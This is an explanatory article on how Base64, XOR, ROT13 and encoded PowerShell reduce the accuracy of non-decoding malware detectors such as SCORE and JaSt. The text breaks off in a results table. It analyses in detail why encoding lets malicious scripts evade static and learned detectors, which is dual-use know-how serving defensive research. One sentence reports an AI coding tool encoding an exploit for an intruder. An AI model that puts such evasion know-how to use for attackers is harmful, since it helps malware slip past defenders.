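# How Base64, XOR, ROT13 and encoded PowerShell affect learned malware detectors that do not decode scripts

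## Scripts, encodings and detectors that read without running

A learned malware detector is a program trained to tell malicious files from harmless ones. Engineers supply many labelled files, and an algorithm adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its verdicts largely agree with the labels. Some learned detectors specialise in scripts, and some of these process any encoded or encrypted parts of a script as they stand, without recovering the original text. Four common ways of producing such parts are Base64, XOR, ROT13 and the encoded commands of PowerShell, the scripting language that comes with Windows. *SCORE* (Erdemir, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of one non-decoding detector on all four. How much an encoding reduces such a detector's accuracy depends on what it changes in the text.

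### Why people obfuscate scripts

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a script as a sequence of instructions that an interpreter can execute automatically. It may be a list of operating system commands or a full program. The interpreter is the software that reads the text and carries out the instructions; Python, Perl, Bash, JavaScript and PowerShell all have one. Much commercial software is compiled into machine code before it reaches users, but a script is usually distributed as text, so anyone who has the file can read what it will do.

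Obfuscating a script makes it harder to read or analyse without changing what it does. According to MITRE's *Encrypted/Encoded File*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, attackers encode files to hide the strings and byte patterns that scanners look for, and the malicious content may become visible only when the file runs. Another entry, *Obfuscated Files or Information*, reports that the hacking group APT28 has obfuscated its payloads, the parts of an attack that do the damage, with Base64, XOR and the cipher RC4.

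Honest developers also obfuscate their code. *The Power of Obfuscation Techniques in Malicious JavaScript Code*, an older measurement study by Xu, Zhang and Zhu, found obfuscated code on the front page of yahoo.com and attributed it to a wish to prevent copying. According to the study, honest developers obfuscate to keep people from reading their code, whereas attackers do it to defeat automatic inspection. But a detector has no access to that purpose, and the resulting text can look much the same.

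People often encode text for reasons other than hiding it. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, the internet standard for these formats, explains that people use them to store or send data through systems that accept only plain ASCII characters. Microsoft's *about PowerShell exe* recommends the encoded-command option for commands with complex quotation marks or curly braces, which can easily get garbled when passed through another program. Attackers face such restrictions too. In one breach of Mexican government systems that MITRE lists, the intruder had the AI coding tool Claude Code encode an exploit in Base64 to get around character restrictions. Base64 alone is therefore weak evidence that a script is malicious.

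### Matching, learning and running

Static detectors judge a script from its text, without running it. The oldest kind is the signature scanner, which compares files with patterns that analysts have written by hand. In YARA, a tool for writing such patterns, a rule contains strings to search for and a Boolean condition that states which of them must be present. A rule might flag every file that contains one phrase exactly six times and another more than ten times. The method is fast and its verdicts are easy to explain, but a rule that looks for a phrase fails once the phrase no longer appears in the file in that form.

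Xu and colleagues took 510 malicious samples that more than 15 of 20 popular antivirus programs already flagged, added another layer of obfuscation to each, and scanned them again. Because they compared the same script before and after one known transformation, any difference in the verdict is due to that transformation. The average detection rate fell from 86.85% to 55.3% after random changes to whitespace, comments and names, and to 45.7% after the researchers split strings into pieces, swapped keywords for variables or rewrote numbers as sums. After encoding, none of the 20 programs detected the samples. The starting rate is high partly because of how the researchers chose their samples, and the products are old. Still, whitespace and comments don't affect what a script does, so a program that stops detecting a script after such changes was probably matching its exact text.

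A learned static detector computes a score from many features of a script, rather than checking it against a hand-written list, and flags the script if the score passes a threshold. Because the score does not depend on any one phrase alone, the detector can tolerate changes that defeat an exact match. But if most malicious scripts in the training data contain long encoded strings and most harmless ones do not, the detector can reach high accuracy by treating encoding itself as the warning sign. Such a feature is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data without indicating malice.

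Dynamic analysis instead runs the script in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records its behaviour. An encoded script decodes itself as it runs. This takes time and carries some risk, and the script may do nothing of interest during the test. De-obfuscation tools try to recover readable code before a detector classifies it. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes another option, in which an application requests a scan when it is ready to pass a script to the scripting engine.

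Static detectors take in text in different forms. Given the Python line `print("hello")`, a byte-based detector receives 14 numbers, one for each character. A token-based detector receives units such as keywords, names or pieces of words. A simple tokeniser would split this line into `print`, an opening bracket, `"hello"` and a closing bracket. Many language models use tokenisers that split rare words further, so a common word like "hello" may stay whole while a random-looking string becomes several tokens.

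A syntax tree is the nested structure that a parser builds from code. For the same line, the tree has a "call" node, and under it an "identifier" node for the name `print` and a "string" node for `"hello"`. The tree omits spacing and most punctuation and records which parts belong to which. *Detecting Fileless Cryptojacking in PowerShell Using AST-Enhanced CodeBERT Models* (Varlioglu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the technique with an ordinary shell command, `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. The tree depends on the code that the parser can read, and a string is a single leaf however much text it contains.

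Two error rates describe how well any of these detectors works. The false negative rate is the share of malicious scripts that a detector passes as harmless. If it passes 6 out of 200 malicious scripts, the rate is 3%, and the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate, is 97%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless scripts that the detector flags. If it flags 2 out of 1,000 harmless scripts, the rate is 0.2%. Splunk's *Malicious PowerShell Process*, a published rule that looks for encoded PowerShell commands, comes with a warning to expect false positives from legitimate scripts and system administrators.

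Lowering the threshold catches more malicious scripts but also flags more harmless ones, so either rate means little without the other. Accuracy, the share of all scripts that a detector classifies correctly, combines the two rates. The detector above classifies 1,192 of 1,200 scripts correctly, or 99.3%. A detector that labels every script harmless would catch no malicious scripts and still classify 1,000 correctly, or 83.3%.

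### Four encodings of "hello"

ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT13 twice restores the original text. Digits, spaces and punctuation do not change, so `print("hello")` becomes `cevag("uryyb")`.

XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. To encode a text with a single-byte key, a program XORs every byte of the text with the same key byte. The letter "h" is 01101000 in ASCII. With the key 0x20, which is 00100000, it becomes 01001000, the code for "H". The same key turns "hello" into "HELLO", because lowercase and capital letters in ASCII differ only in that bit. The C library function described in GNU's *Obfuscating Data* uses the key 0x2A, which turns "hello" into "BOFFE". Many keys produce bytes that can't be displayed as text. As with ROT13,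 applying the same operation again restores the original text.

Base64 changes more. It takes three bytes at a time, 24 bits in all, and cuts them into four groups of six. Each group is a number from 0 to 63, and a fixed table assigns it a character: the capital letters, the small letters, the digits, then "+" and "/". The first three letters of "hello" work out as follows:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
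| Letters | h, e, l |
| Bytes | 01101000 01100101 01101100 |
| Groups of six bits | 011010 000110 010101 101100 |
| Numbers | 26, 6, 21, 44 |
| Characters | a, G, V, s |

The remaining two letters, "lo", take up 16 bits. The encoder adds two zero bits to fill the third group and writes "=" in place of the missing fourth character. The result is "aGVsbG8=". In general, *n* bytes become 4 × ⌈*n*/3⌉ characters (the brackets mean rounding up), which makes long texts about a third longer.

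This regrouping does not preserve the pattern of letters. "Hello" has a double "l", but its Base64 form has no double character. It does contain two Gs, which come from different letters. The first combines the end of "H" with the start of "e", and the other combines the end of the second "l" with the start of "o".

For the same reason, the encoded form of a word depends on its position in the text. With one space in front, "hello" becomes "IGhlbGxv"; with two, "ICBoZWxsbw==". A third space restores the original grouping, so only three forms exist. When an analyst marks a string in a rule as Base64, the signature tool YARA searches for all three forms, after trimming the characters at either end that depend on the neighbouring text. For "hello", the trimmed versions are "aGVsbG", "hlbGxv" and "oZWxsb". This search finds a known phrase inside encoded text without decoding anything, but only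 if the analyst thought of the phrase beforehand.

PowerShell's encoded-command option uses Base64, but Microsoft specifies that the text must first be in UTF-16LE, a character format that uses two bytes for each ordinary letter. For English letters, the second byte is always zero. The word "hello" therefore takes ten bytes, and its encoded form is "aABlAGwAbABvAA==", twice the length of the plain Base64 version. Base64 represents six zero bits as a capital "A", which accounts for 6 of the 14 characters before the padding in this example. An experienced analyst can often recognise an encoded PowerShell command at a glance by its many As.

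### What the encodings do to entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a text uses its symbols. For symbols with frequencies *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits per character is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A text that repeats one character has zero entropy, and entropy is highest when all symbols are equally common. In "hello", "l" has a frequency of 2/5 and the other three letters have a frequency of 1/5 each, so the entropy is *H* = 0.4 × 1.32 + 3 × 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.92 bits.

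| Form | Text | Characters | Symbols it can use | Entropy (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | hello | 5 | any | 1.92 |
| ROT13 | uryyb | 5 | same as the original | 1.92 |
| XOR with 0x20 | HELLO | 5 | any of 256 byte values | 1.92 |
| Base64 | aGVsbG8= | 8 | 64, plus "=" | 2.75 |
| PowerShell encoded command | aABlAGwAbABvAA== | 16 | 64, plus "=" | 2.78 |

ROT13 and XOR with a fixed single byte only relabel the symbols. Every "l" becomes the same new symbol, so the frequencies carry over and the entropy does not change. A detector that relied on entropy alone could not tell "uryyb" from "hello". In a long English text "e" is usually the most frequent letter, and after ROT13 "r" is as frequent as "e" was. Codebreakers use such patterns to undo these ciphers without knowing the shift.

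Base64 raises the per-character entropy of "hello" in the table, which is consistent with Josefsson's statement that base encoding adds no entropy to the text. Josefsson is referring to uncertainty about the whole message, which does not change because anyone can convert either form into the other. The table's figures come from counting characters one at a time, so they depend on how the text is divided. Josefsson adds that the encoding leaves a characteristic distribution of symbols, which is itself a kind of signature. Base64 cannot exceed about six bits per character, however random the input, because it draws almost entirely on 64 symbols, while raw bytes can reach eight.

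Erdemir and colleagues report a mean "byte entropy" of 9.5 for their training scripts. The entropy of single bytes cannot exceed 8 bits, so they must have used another unit or scale, or made an error. Varlioglu and colleagues found higher entropy in malicious PowerShell scripts than in harmless ones, and attribute the difference to obfuscation, encoding and the loops in longer scripts. Compressed images and random identifiers can produce high entropy, as can hidden code. Length also limits entropy, and a string of eight characters cannot exceed three bits per character, so the values for "hello" illustrate the arithmetic but would make poor thresholds.

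### Keys, and the difference from encryption

Base64 and ROT13 have no secret key, so anyone who recognises the format can decode the text. Josefsson warns that Base64 "does not provide any computational confidentiality", and people have revealed passwords in error reports because they thought the encoding protected them. Encoded PowerShell commands are no safer, since they also use Base64.

XOR uses a key, but a single-byte key has only 256 possible values, and zero leaves the text unchanged. GNU compares its own fixed-key XOR function to ROT13 and states that it is not true encryption. YARA can search for a known string under every single-byte key at once. Longer keys are harder to handle. MITRE records that Havoc, an attack framework, has hidden its command strings by XORing them with the ten-character key "01-01-1900". Encoding "hello" with that key would combine one "l" with a hyphen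 and the other with the character "0", producing different bytes, so letter frequencies would no longer carry over directly. The key still repeats every ten characters, and an analyst with enough text can use that repetition to help break the encoding.

Ciphers such as AES, when used with a strong key, produce output that looks random to anyone without the key, and trying every key is infeasible. MITRE's *Deobfuscate/Decode Files or Information* lists a program called ANELLDR that decrypts its payload with AES and then runs it in memory. If a script that decrypts itself contains the key, an analyst can extract it. If the script fetches the key from a server, or derives it from the machine it is meant to attack, the file alone may not be enough to recover the text. This limits every tool that decodes scripts before classifying them. For a detector that never decodes, Base64 and AES differ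 much less, because it can't read the hidden text in either case. It can only use differences in the encoded characters and the readable code around them.

### Encoded strings and encoded scripts

How much code remains readable depends more on how much of the script the author encodes than on which encoding they choose. In string-level encoding, the author encodes some text values inside the script and leaves the surrounding code readable. Encoding the string in `print("hello")` with Base64 would replace `hello` with `aGVsbG8=` and add a call to a decoding function. The syntax tree would gain a node or two and still contain the name `print`. In a longer script, the loops, function calls and imported libraries would remain readable, but web addresses, file names and messages would not.

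Whole-script encoding treats the entire program as one block of data. The line `print("hello")` becomes "cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik=", which hides both the name `print` and the greeting. The encoded text still contains "hlbGxv", the second of the three search strings for "hello". A thousand-line program would likewise become one long string, which is a single leaf in the syntax tree.

An interpreter cannot run such a block directly, so the script's author adds a decoder stub, a short piece of readable code that decodes the block and runs the result. Xu and colleagues describe this in JavaScript, where attackers attach a decoding function to the encoded code and then use functions that run text as code. They suggest that detectors should examine what a script passes to those functions. A stub is usually small and rather uniform, and harmless scripts that unpack themselves also need one. Its presence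 shows that the script hides something but gives very little information about the hidden content.

An encoded PowerShell command needs no decoding stub in the script, because the PowerShell program itself decodes it. The visible part is then a command line with the program's name, some options and the encoded block. The options can suggest malicious use. In a cryptojacking attack (the secret use of someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency) that Varlioglu and colleagues reproduce, the readable options hide the window and bypass PowerShell's restrictions on running scripts. However, administrators sometimes use the same options for routine jobs.

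Many scripts fall between these two forms, such as a readable installer that carries one large encoded block. Authors can also stack encodings, since encoded text can be encoded again. A static detector that does not decode processes only the outermost layer. If an author encodes the strings in a script and then encodes the whole script, the detector can no longer use the readable structure that the first step left intact.

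## What an undecoded script still shows, and how a network learns from it

When an author encodes only the strings in a script, its syntax tree changes very little. These are simplified trees for `print("hello")` before and after Base64 encoding of the greeting, with the decoding function written as `decode`:

```
print("hello")              print(decode("aGVsbG8="))

call                        call
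  identifier: print           identifier: print
  string: hello               call
                                identifier: decode
                                string: aGVsbG8=
```

The encoded version has two more nodes. With ROT13 or XOR, the tree would have the same shape, and only the decoding function's name and the string's text would differ. A script that decodes fifty strings this way gains about a hundred nodes, so heavy string-level encoding alters the tree noticeably.

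Encoding a whole script replaces its syntax tree with the tree of the stub that decodes and runs it. The line `run(decode("cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik="))`, where `run` stands for a function that executes text as code, has five nodes: two calls, two identifiers and a string. A thousand-line program wrapped in the same stub has five nodes of the same types, though its string is longer and contains different characters.

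### Same tree, same verdict

This sets a limit on any detector that uses node types alone. Let *T*(*s*) be the ordered list of node types in a script *s*. The detector's score is *g*(*T*(*s*)), where *g* is the function it learned in training. Suppose scripts *a* and *b* use the same stub, but *a* contains a harmless program and *b* a malicious one, each encoded whole. Then *T*(*a*) = *T*(*b*), so *g*(*T*(*a*)) = *g*(*T*(*b*)). More training data or a larger network would change *g*, but the two scripts would still get the same score.

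Suppose a company receives 100 scripts with this stub, of which 60 are malicious and 40 are harmless. The detector must either flag them all, causing 40 false alarms, or pass them all, missing the 60 malicious ones. Within this group, its true positive rate equals its false positive rate at every threshold.

The argument holds only if harmless and malicious scripts use the same stub. If attackers and honest developers use different packing tools, their scripts' trees differ, and a detector can learn to tell the tools apart. Such a detector would fail once both groups used the same tool. That is a realistic worry in JavaScript, where harmless and malicious files can share obfuscators, as Stokes, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) note in *ScriptNet*. The argument also does not apply to detectors that use information besides node types, such as the block's length or bytes.

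*JaSt*, by Fass, Krawczyk and colleagues, describes a real case of identical trees. Its JavaScript detector, also called JaSt, uses only node types and was tested on malicious email attachments from 2017 and early 2018. Attackers had given functions and variables random names so that every recipient got a different file, but all the files within each wave of emails had the same tree. JaSt classified four such waves from June 2017 as harmless, with 213, 355, 578 and 1,049 files. These 2,195 files were 44% of that month's 4,987 malicious files. In most other large waves the shared tree helped the defenders, because one correct verdict applied to hundreds of files.

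All the files in these waves were malicious, and the attackers had changed names rather than encoding whole scripts. The case therefore confirms that files with the same tree get the same verdict, but it does not show a harmless file and a malicious one sharing a tree. The misses also depended on the training data. The researchers had trained JaSt only on files from earlier months, and when they trained it on a random sample from the whole period, it missed very few files.

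### Does a reversible encoding destroy information?

One objection is that Base64, XOR and ROT13 are reversible, so an encoded script contains everything that the plain one did. By the standard measure of information, this is correct. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*) between a script *X* and its label *Y* is the number of bits by which knowing the script reduces uncertainty about the label. Processing the script with any function *t* cannot increase it:

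*I*(*t*(*X*);*Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

If *t* is reversible, the same rule applies to its inverse, so the two sides must be equal. Encoding a script is reversible and therefore loses no information. Reducing a script to node types loses its names and strings, which can't be recovered from a list such as "call, identifier, string". Within a group of scripts that have the same stub, the node types contain no information about the label.

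The objection is more serious for detectors that keep the bytes, since the hidden program is still in their input. But mutual information assumes unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In theory these reveal the enemy's plans, but only to someone who can break the cipher. Their alternative measure depends on a family *V* of models that the observer is able to use:

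*I*ᵥ(*X*→*Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*)

Here *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest average loss that any model in *V* can achieve with the script, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest without it. The loss for a prediction is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct label. Suppose half of all scripts are malicious and all have the same stub. A model restricted to node types can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, so its loss is 1 bit with or without the script, and the usable information is zero. If a model that decodes the scripts first can give the correct label a probability of 90% each time, its loss falls to 0.15 bits, and the usable information is 0.85 bits.

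Under this measure, processing can create usable information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues put the information that ordinary language models can use in text encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher, at close to zero before decryption. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with 𝒱-Usable Information* (2021) applies the measure to datasets and also says that encryption leaves the information in the text but makes it unusable to the model.

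ROT13 and single-byte XOR are much easier for a network to learn from than RSA because they only replace each character with a fixed substitute. Many networks learn a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each byte value. If every script in training and use had the same ROT13 or XOR encoding, the network could learn the same embeddings for different byte values and do exactly as well as on plain text. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) notes a similar effect in packed executables, which are programs compressed or encrypted inside a small unpacking program. If the packer uses XOR with a fixed key, distinctive byte sequences may remain distinctive after packing. However, a network trained on plain scripts has learned "print" but not its ROT13 form, "cevag", and each new XOR key produces another set of patterns.

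In Base64, every four characters encode three bytes, so a network could in principle learn to decode it from short stretches of text. It could also memorise common fragments. Any script that starts with the Python line `import os` encodes to text starting with "aW1wb3J0IG9z", and a network can associate that string with a label without decoding it. If the phrase appears later in the script, it has three possible forms, and the network needs examples of each. AES with an unknown key leaves no comparable patterns for a network to learn.

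Even if a network's architecture allows it to use some information, training may not teach it to do so. If encoding alone predicts most labels, learning about the content can correct few of the remaining errors. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) describes a related experiment with executables. Most of the packed files in the training data were malicious, so the models could have learned that packing means malware. To find out, the researchers packed both harmless and malicious test files with UPX, a popular packer, which changed how the files looked without changing what they did, and scanned them again. However, a packed executable still has a readable header, unlike an encoded script.

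### How SCORE represents a script

Erdemir and colleagues built SCORE at Amazon Web Services for server scripts in Python, Perl and Bash. It first parses each script into a syntax tree with tree-sitter, an open-source parser. The Python line `import base64` becomes an "import statement" node with an identifier below it for `base64`, Python's Base64 library. The line `import json`, which loads a library for an ordinary data format, produces the same node types. SCORE does not cover PowerShell, so it builds no separate tree for an encoded PowerShell command, which would normally appear as a string or an argument inside a script in another language.

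SCORE then gives equivalent nodes the same name in all three languages. Tree-sitter, for example, calls the top node "program" in Bash, "module" in Python and "source file" in Perl. With shared names, the network can apply what it learns in one language to another. This matters most for Perl, which accounts for only 2,084 of about 75,000 training scripts.

Next, SCORE pairs each node with the raw bytes of the code it represents. The identifier in `import base64` is paired with the text "base64", and an encoded string with its encoded characters. These pairs are the main difference between SCORE and detectors like JaSt.

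The network takes in a sequence, so SCORE has to put the nodes in order. Take a script that defines a function `greet`, which prints "hello", and then calls it. A simplified tree has nine nodes, and there are two common ways to list them:

| Order | Sequence of nodes |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first | module, function definition, call, identifier `greet`, block, identifier `greet`, call, identifier `print`, string "hello" |
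| Depth-first | module, function definition, identifier `greet`, block, call, identifier `print`, string "hello", call, identifier `greet` |

Breadth-first order lists the tree level by level, from the top down. Depth-first order follows each branch to its end before starting the next. If SCORE kept only four nodes, breadth-first order would keep the call at the end of the script but lose the contents of the function, while depth-first order would keep more of the function but lose the final call. SCORE detected more malware with breadth-first order, and Erdemir and colleagues attribute this to the node limit, since breadth-first order covers more of a long script. However, breadth-first order also drops the deepest nodes first, and these often include strings.

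The preprint describes a second representation based on syntax highlighting, the colouring of code in text editors. It labels parts of the code, for example marking `import` as a keyword that controls imports, and pairs each label with the bytes it covers. It records less nesting than a tree does and keeps up to 2,048 pairs.

### From nodes to a verdict

SCORE's network begins with convolutions, which are filters that slide along a sequence and respond to short patterns. For the bytes, it learns an embedding for each byte value and then applies 64 filters that are 16 bytes wide, 128 that are 32 bytes wide and 192 that are 128 bytes wide. Even the narrowest are wide enough to respond to the encoded form of `import os`. Separate filters process the node names. The preprint uses widths from 6 to 18 for these, while a shorter version of the paper adds widths from 1 to 3.

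A so-called highway layer then mixes the filtered values with the original ones:

*y* = *H*(*x*) · *T*(*x*) + *x* · *C*(*x*)

*H*(*x*) is a transformed version of the input. The network learns *T*, which controls how much of *H*(*x*) to pass on, and *C*, which controls how much of the original input to keep. SCORE joins the results for names and bytes into one list of numbers for each node.

These lists go into a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each item to the next. One half runs forwards and the other backwards, so the result for each node can reflect code on either side of it. SCORE uses two layers with a hidden size of 256. An attention module then gives some positions more weight than others, and a final layer estimates the probability *ŷ* that the script is malicious.

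Training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss over *N* scripts, where *y* is 1 for malicious scripts and 0 for harmless ones:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *ŷ* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *ŷ*)]

If the network gives a malicious script a 0.9 probability of being malicious, the loss is 0.11. If it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Working out what an encoded string contains reduces the loss only where it improves the verdict. Erdemir and colleagues confirm that their models learn whether the features of obfuscated scripts are malicious or benign, and do not de-obfuscate the code.

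A second version of SCORE keeps the tree as a graph. Each node starts with numbers for its name and bytes, and then exchanges messages with its neighbours:

*m*(*j*→*i*) = *f*ₘ(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ, *e*ᵢⱼ)

new *h*ᵢ = *f*ₙ(*h*ᵢ, Σⱼ *m*(*j*→*i*))

Here *h*ᵢ describes node *i*, *e*ᵢⱼ describes the link between nodes *i* and *j* and is the same for every link, and *f*ₘ and *f*ₙ are small learned networks. After five rounds, *h*ᵢ reflects code up to five links away. The model then combines all the nodes into one vector for the script, using learned weights that can suppress irrelevant nodes.

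In training, this version compares scripts in pairs. Its loss is the average of (*ℓ* − *s*)²/4, where *s* is the similarity of the two vectors, from −1 to 1, and *ℓ* is 1 for pairs that belong together and −1 for pairs that do not. Scripts can belong together because both are harmless, both are malicious, or both come from the same malware family. A separate classifier, XGBoost, then classifies each script from its vector. The graph version takes about 250 milliseconds per script on an ordinary processor, compared with 45 milliseconds for the sequential one. It has no advantage on a script encoded whole, because the script's tree has only five nodes and so almost no structure for the messages to carry.

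### What the input limits cut off

To save memory, SCORE keeps at most 700 nodes per script and at most 512 byte tokens of text. The preprint's wording suggests that the second limit applies to each node, in which case SCORE could process at most 358,400 bytes per script. That is less than a third of any script larger than 1.2 MB. Such scripts made up 40% of the training files, and 60% of them were malicious. Since half of all the training scripts were malicious, nearly half of the malicious ones were larger than 1.2 MB.

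Erdemir and colleagues found that these limits caused most of SCORE's missed detections, because the harmful code came late in a long file. They suggest moving a window along the whole script and combining the results. Raising the limits would dilute the information in short scripts, because they would need more padding.

When a whole script is encoded, the node limit hardly matters because the stub has so few nodes. The byte limit matters much more. In Base64, 512 characters represent 384 bytes of the original program, perhaps a dozen lines. In an encoded PowerShell command, which uses two bytes for each letter, they represent 192 characters. If SCORE discards everything past the limit, it also loses the length of the block, so a string of 600 characters would look as long as one of 600,000. The network would have only the stub and the opening of the program, which is often a list of imports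 that many harmless scripts share.

### Does SCORE use the encoded bytes?

Erdemir and colleagues describe SCORE's handling of encoded text in two ways. In their discussion of limitations, they write that it treats obfuscated code as a single chunk or token "without processing their corresponding byte-strings", but they also credit the structure "and bytestrings of the scripts" for its accuracy on Base64, XOR and ROT13. In the shorter version of the paper, they also say that combining nodes and bytes helps make SCORE resilient to obfuscation.

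"Processing" probably means decoding, and the encoded characters probably go into the network unchanged. The published design pairs every node with its bytes and has no step that recognises and removes encoded strings. The analysis of false alarms supports this reading because it shows that unusual text inside strings affects the verdict. SCORE often flagged harmless scripts that contained long runs of hard-coded numbers or non-English characters, and the researchers traced these errors to the byte features, since node names do not record what a string contains.

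On this reading, the identical-tree argument does not strictly apply to SCORE, because two scripts with the same stub still have different bytes. SCORE could classify them differently if the first 512 bytes of each block contained patterns it had learned. If SCORE instead ignored the bytes of encoded strings, it could not tell the two scripts apart.

Training the same network with and without the byte features would show how much they contribute. The published comparisons do not measure this. They include SAST, an existing classifier that uses only the tree, and a network that uses only bytes, but both also differ from SCORE in other ways. SCORE's accuracy of over 98% on test scripts with Base64 could therefore come from the readable code, the encoded characters, or both.

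The researchers propose reducing the false alarms by adjusting the balance between tree and byte features. Giving the bytes less weight would probably mean fewer false alarms on lists of numbers and foreign text. But it would also make SCORE more like a detector that uses only node types, which is less able to tell apart scripts that share a stub.

### What other detectors take in

JaSt discards more of the script than SCORE does. Its parser, Esprima, distinguishes 69 kinds of JavaScript node, which Fass and colleagues merge into 19 groups, so that "for" and "while" loops both become "statement". The line `var x = this["a"]("b")` becomes a list of nine units, starting with identifier, expression, literal, expression. JaSt takes every sequence of four consecutive units, six in this example, and records how often each occurs. Of the 130,321 possible sequences, only 2,457 appeared in the data.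 A random forest of 500 decision trees uses these frequencies to classify the script.

Changing "a" and "b" in that line to any other strings, encoded or not, would leave JaSt's input the same. The input is therefore the same whether an author uses Base64, XOR or ROT13, as long as the decoding code has the same structure. A call to a decoding function adds a few sequences. When the whole script is encoded, only the stub's sequences remain, and the encoded block's length and characters have no effect.

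The shape of a script's syntax tree can be very informative when a detector can parse the decoded script. Rusak, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2018), in *AST-Based Deep Learning for Detecting Malicious PowerShell*, sorted malicious scripts into eight malware families with 85% accuracy using only the tree's depth and number of nodes. But they decoded each script from Base64 before parsing it; otherwise, they would have had only the commands that launch the encoded scripts. All the scripts were malicious, so the experiment did not test whether tree shape separates malware from harmless code.

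Byte-level detectors keep everything that JaSt discards. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (Raff, Fleshman and colleagues, 2020) describes the network now known as MalConv2. It was designed for Windows executables, and Erdemir and colleagues later trained it on scripts. The network gives each byte an embedding of eight numbers and applies filters 256 bytes wide, moving 64 bytes at a time. For each filter, it keeps only the strongest response in the file. Training needs detailed calculations only where those responses occurred, so the network can process files of any length. The longest file in the tests was 271 MB. A short stub can still affect the verdict on a huge file if it triggers a filter strongly enough.

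MalConv2 also has a gating mechanism that combines evidence from distant parts of a file. It summarises the whole file and uses the summary to scale each position by a factor between 0 and 1. In one malicious program, the web addresses that attackers used to control it were more than 6,000 bytes away from the code that connected to the internet. Ten filters responded to the connection code with gating, and none did without it. String-level encoding hides text such as web addresses, so it would interfere with this mechanism. All four encodings change the bytes that MalConv2 receives, and a 256-byte window on Base64 text covers only 192 bytes of the original.

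ScriptNet, by Stokes and colleagues, takes a similar approach to JavaScript but reads only the first 60,000 bytes, which hold 45,000 bytes of original code if all of it is in Base64. It splits the text into parts, applies filters 10 bytes wide to each, and passes the strongest responses from each part in order to an LSTM. Ten characters of Base64 cover only about seven bytes of the original, so later stages have to piece together longer phrases. The input can change even without obfuscation, because the same JavaScript file can be stored with one or two bytes per letter.

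In the same tests, a simpler network that processed only the first 200 bytes of each script reached 97.0% accuracy. Calling every script malicious would have scored 87.6%, because most of the test files were malicious. The start of a file was therefore quite informative in that collection, but it may reflect which tool or campaign produced the file more than what the file does.

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained CodeBERT, a network of 125 million parameters that takes tokens as input, on code and its documentation. They mostly hid 15% of the tokens and had the network predict them from the rest, but also trained it to detect tokens that another model had replaced. The training code came from GitHub and covered Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go. It did not include Bash, Perl or PowerShell, although researchers have since used CodeBERT in detectors for all three. In the version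 that Erdemir and colleagues tested, CodeBERT converts a script into a list of numbers, and XGBoost classifies the script from those numbers.

All four encodings change the tokens that CodeBERT receives. ROT13 turns the common word `print` into `cevag`, which the tokeniser will probably split into several pieces, and XOR can produce characters that rarely occur in code. A Base64 block becomes a long run of fragments that are hard to predict from their neighbours, unlike the tokens in the code CodeBERT learned from. String-level encoding adds a decoding call but leaves the other tokens outside the string unchanged. However, CodeBERT interprets each token in the light of the others, so encoding one string can also change the numbers it computes for readable code.

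| Detector | Input | Effect of encoding one string | What remains after encoding the whole script |
|---|---|---|---|
| JaSt | Frequencies of four-unit sequences | A few sequences from the decoding call | Sequences from the stub |
| SCORE | Up to 700 nodes with their bytes | Extra nodes and different bytes for the string | Nodes and names in the stub, and the start of the block |
| MalConv2 | All bytes | Different bytes for the string, and the decoding call | The stub and all the encoded bytes |
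| ScriptNet | First 60,000 bytes | The same, if the string is within the limit | The stub and encoded bytes within the limit |
| CodeBERT | Tokens | Different tokens for the string, which can affect how the network represents the rest | Tokens from the stub and fragments of the block |

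## Accuracy on test sets that already contain obfuscated scripts

Many scripts are already obfuscated when researchers collect them, so a simple way to test a detector that does not decode is to measure its accuracy on the obfuscated scripts in an ordinary test set. Erdemir and colleagues did this for SCORE and reported accuracies above 98% for Base64, XOR and ROT13, but only 70.58% for encoded PowerShell commands. Such figures show how well a detector handles the obfuscation in a particular collection. They do not isolate the effect of an encoding, because scripts with and without it also differ in purpose, length and origin.

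### SCORE's scripts and main result

Erdemir and colleagues collected 412,257 Python, Bash and Perl scripts, of which 48,259 were malicious. Most of these came from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products. The other 9,376 came from Amazon's honeypot, a decoy system that records what attackers do. The harmless scripts came from newly installed cloud computers and from GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity.

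The researchers drew 90,000 scripts at random from this collection, half of them malicious. They split these 10:1:1 into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set, so the test set has about 7,500 scripts, 3,750 of them malicious.

SCORE counted a VirusTotal script as malicious only if at least ten antivirus products had flagged it. This rule makes the labels more reliable but favours malware that antivirus products can recognise. In the JavaScript experiment by Xu and colleagues, encoding hid known malware from all 20 antivirus products. Well-encoded scripts are therefore probably rarer in SCORE's malicious set than among real attacks. The 839 malicious test scripts (22%) that security engineers verified by hand are an exception.

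The best version of SCORE lists the syntax tree breadth-first. It found 98.1% of the malicious test scripts and flagged 0.17% of the harmless ones. Erdemir and colleagues compared it with two antivirus products and several other learned detectors:

| Detector | Input | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Whole file, matched against signatures | 17.0% | 0% |
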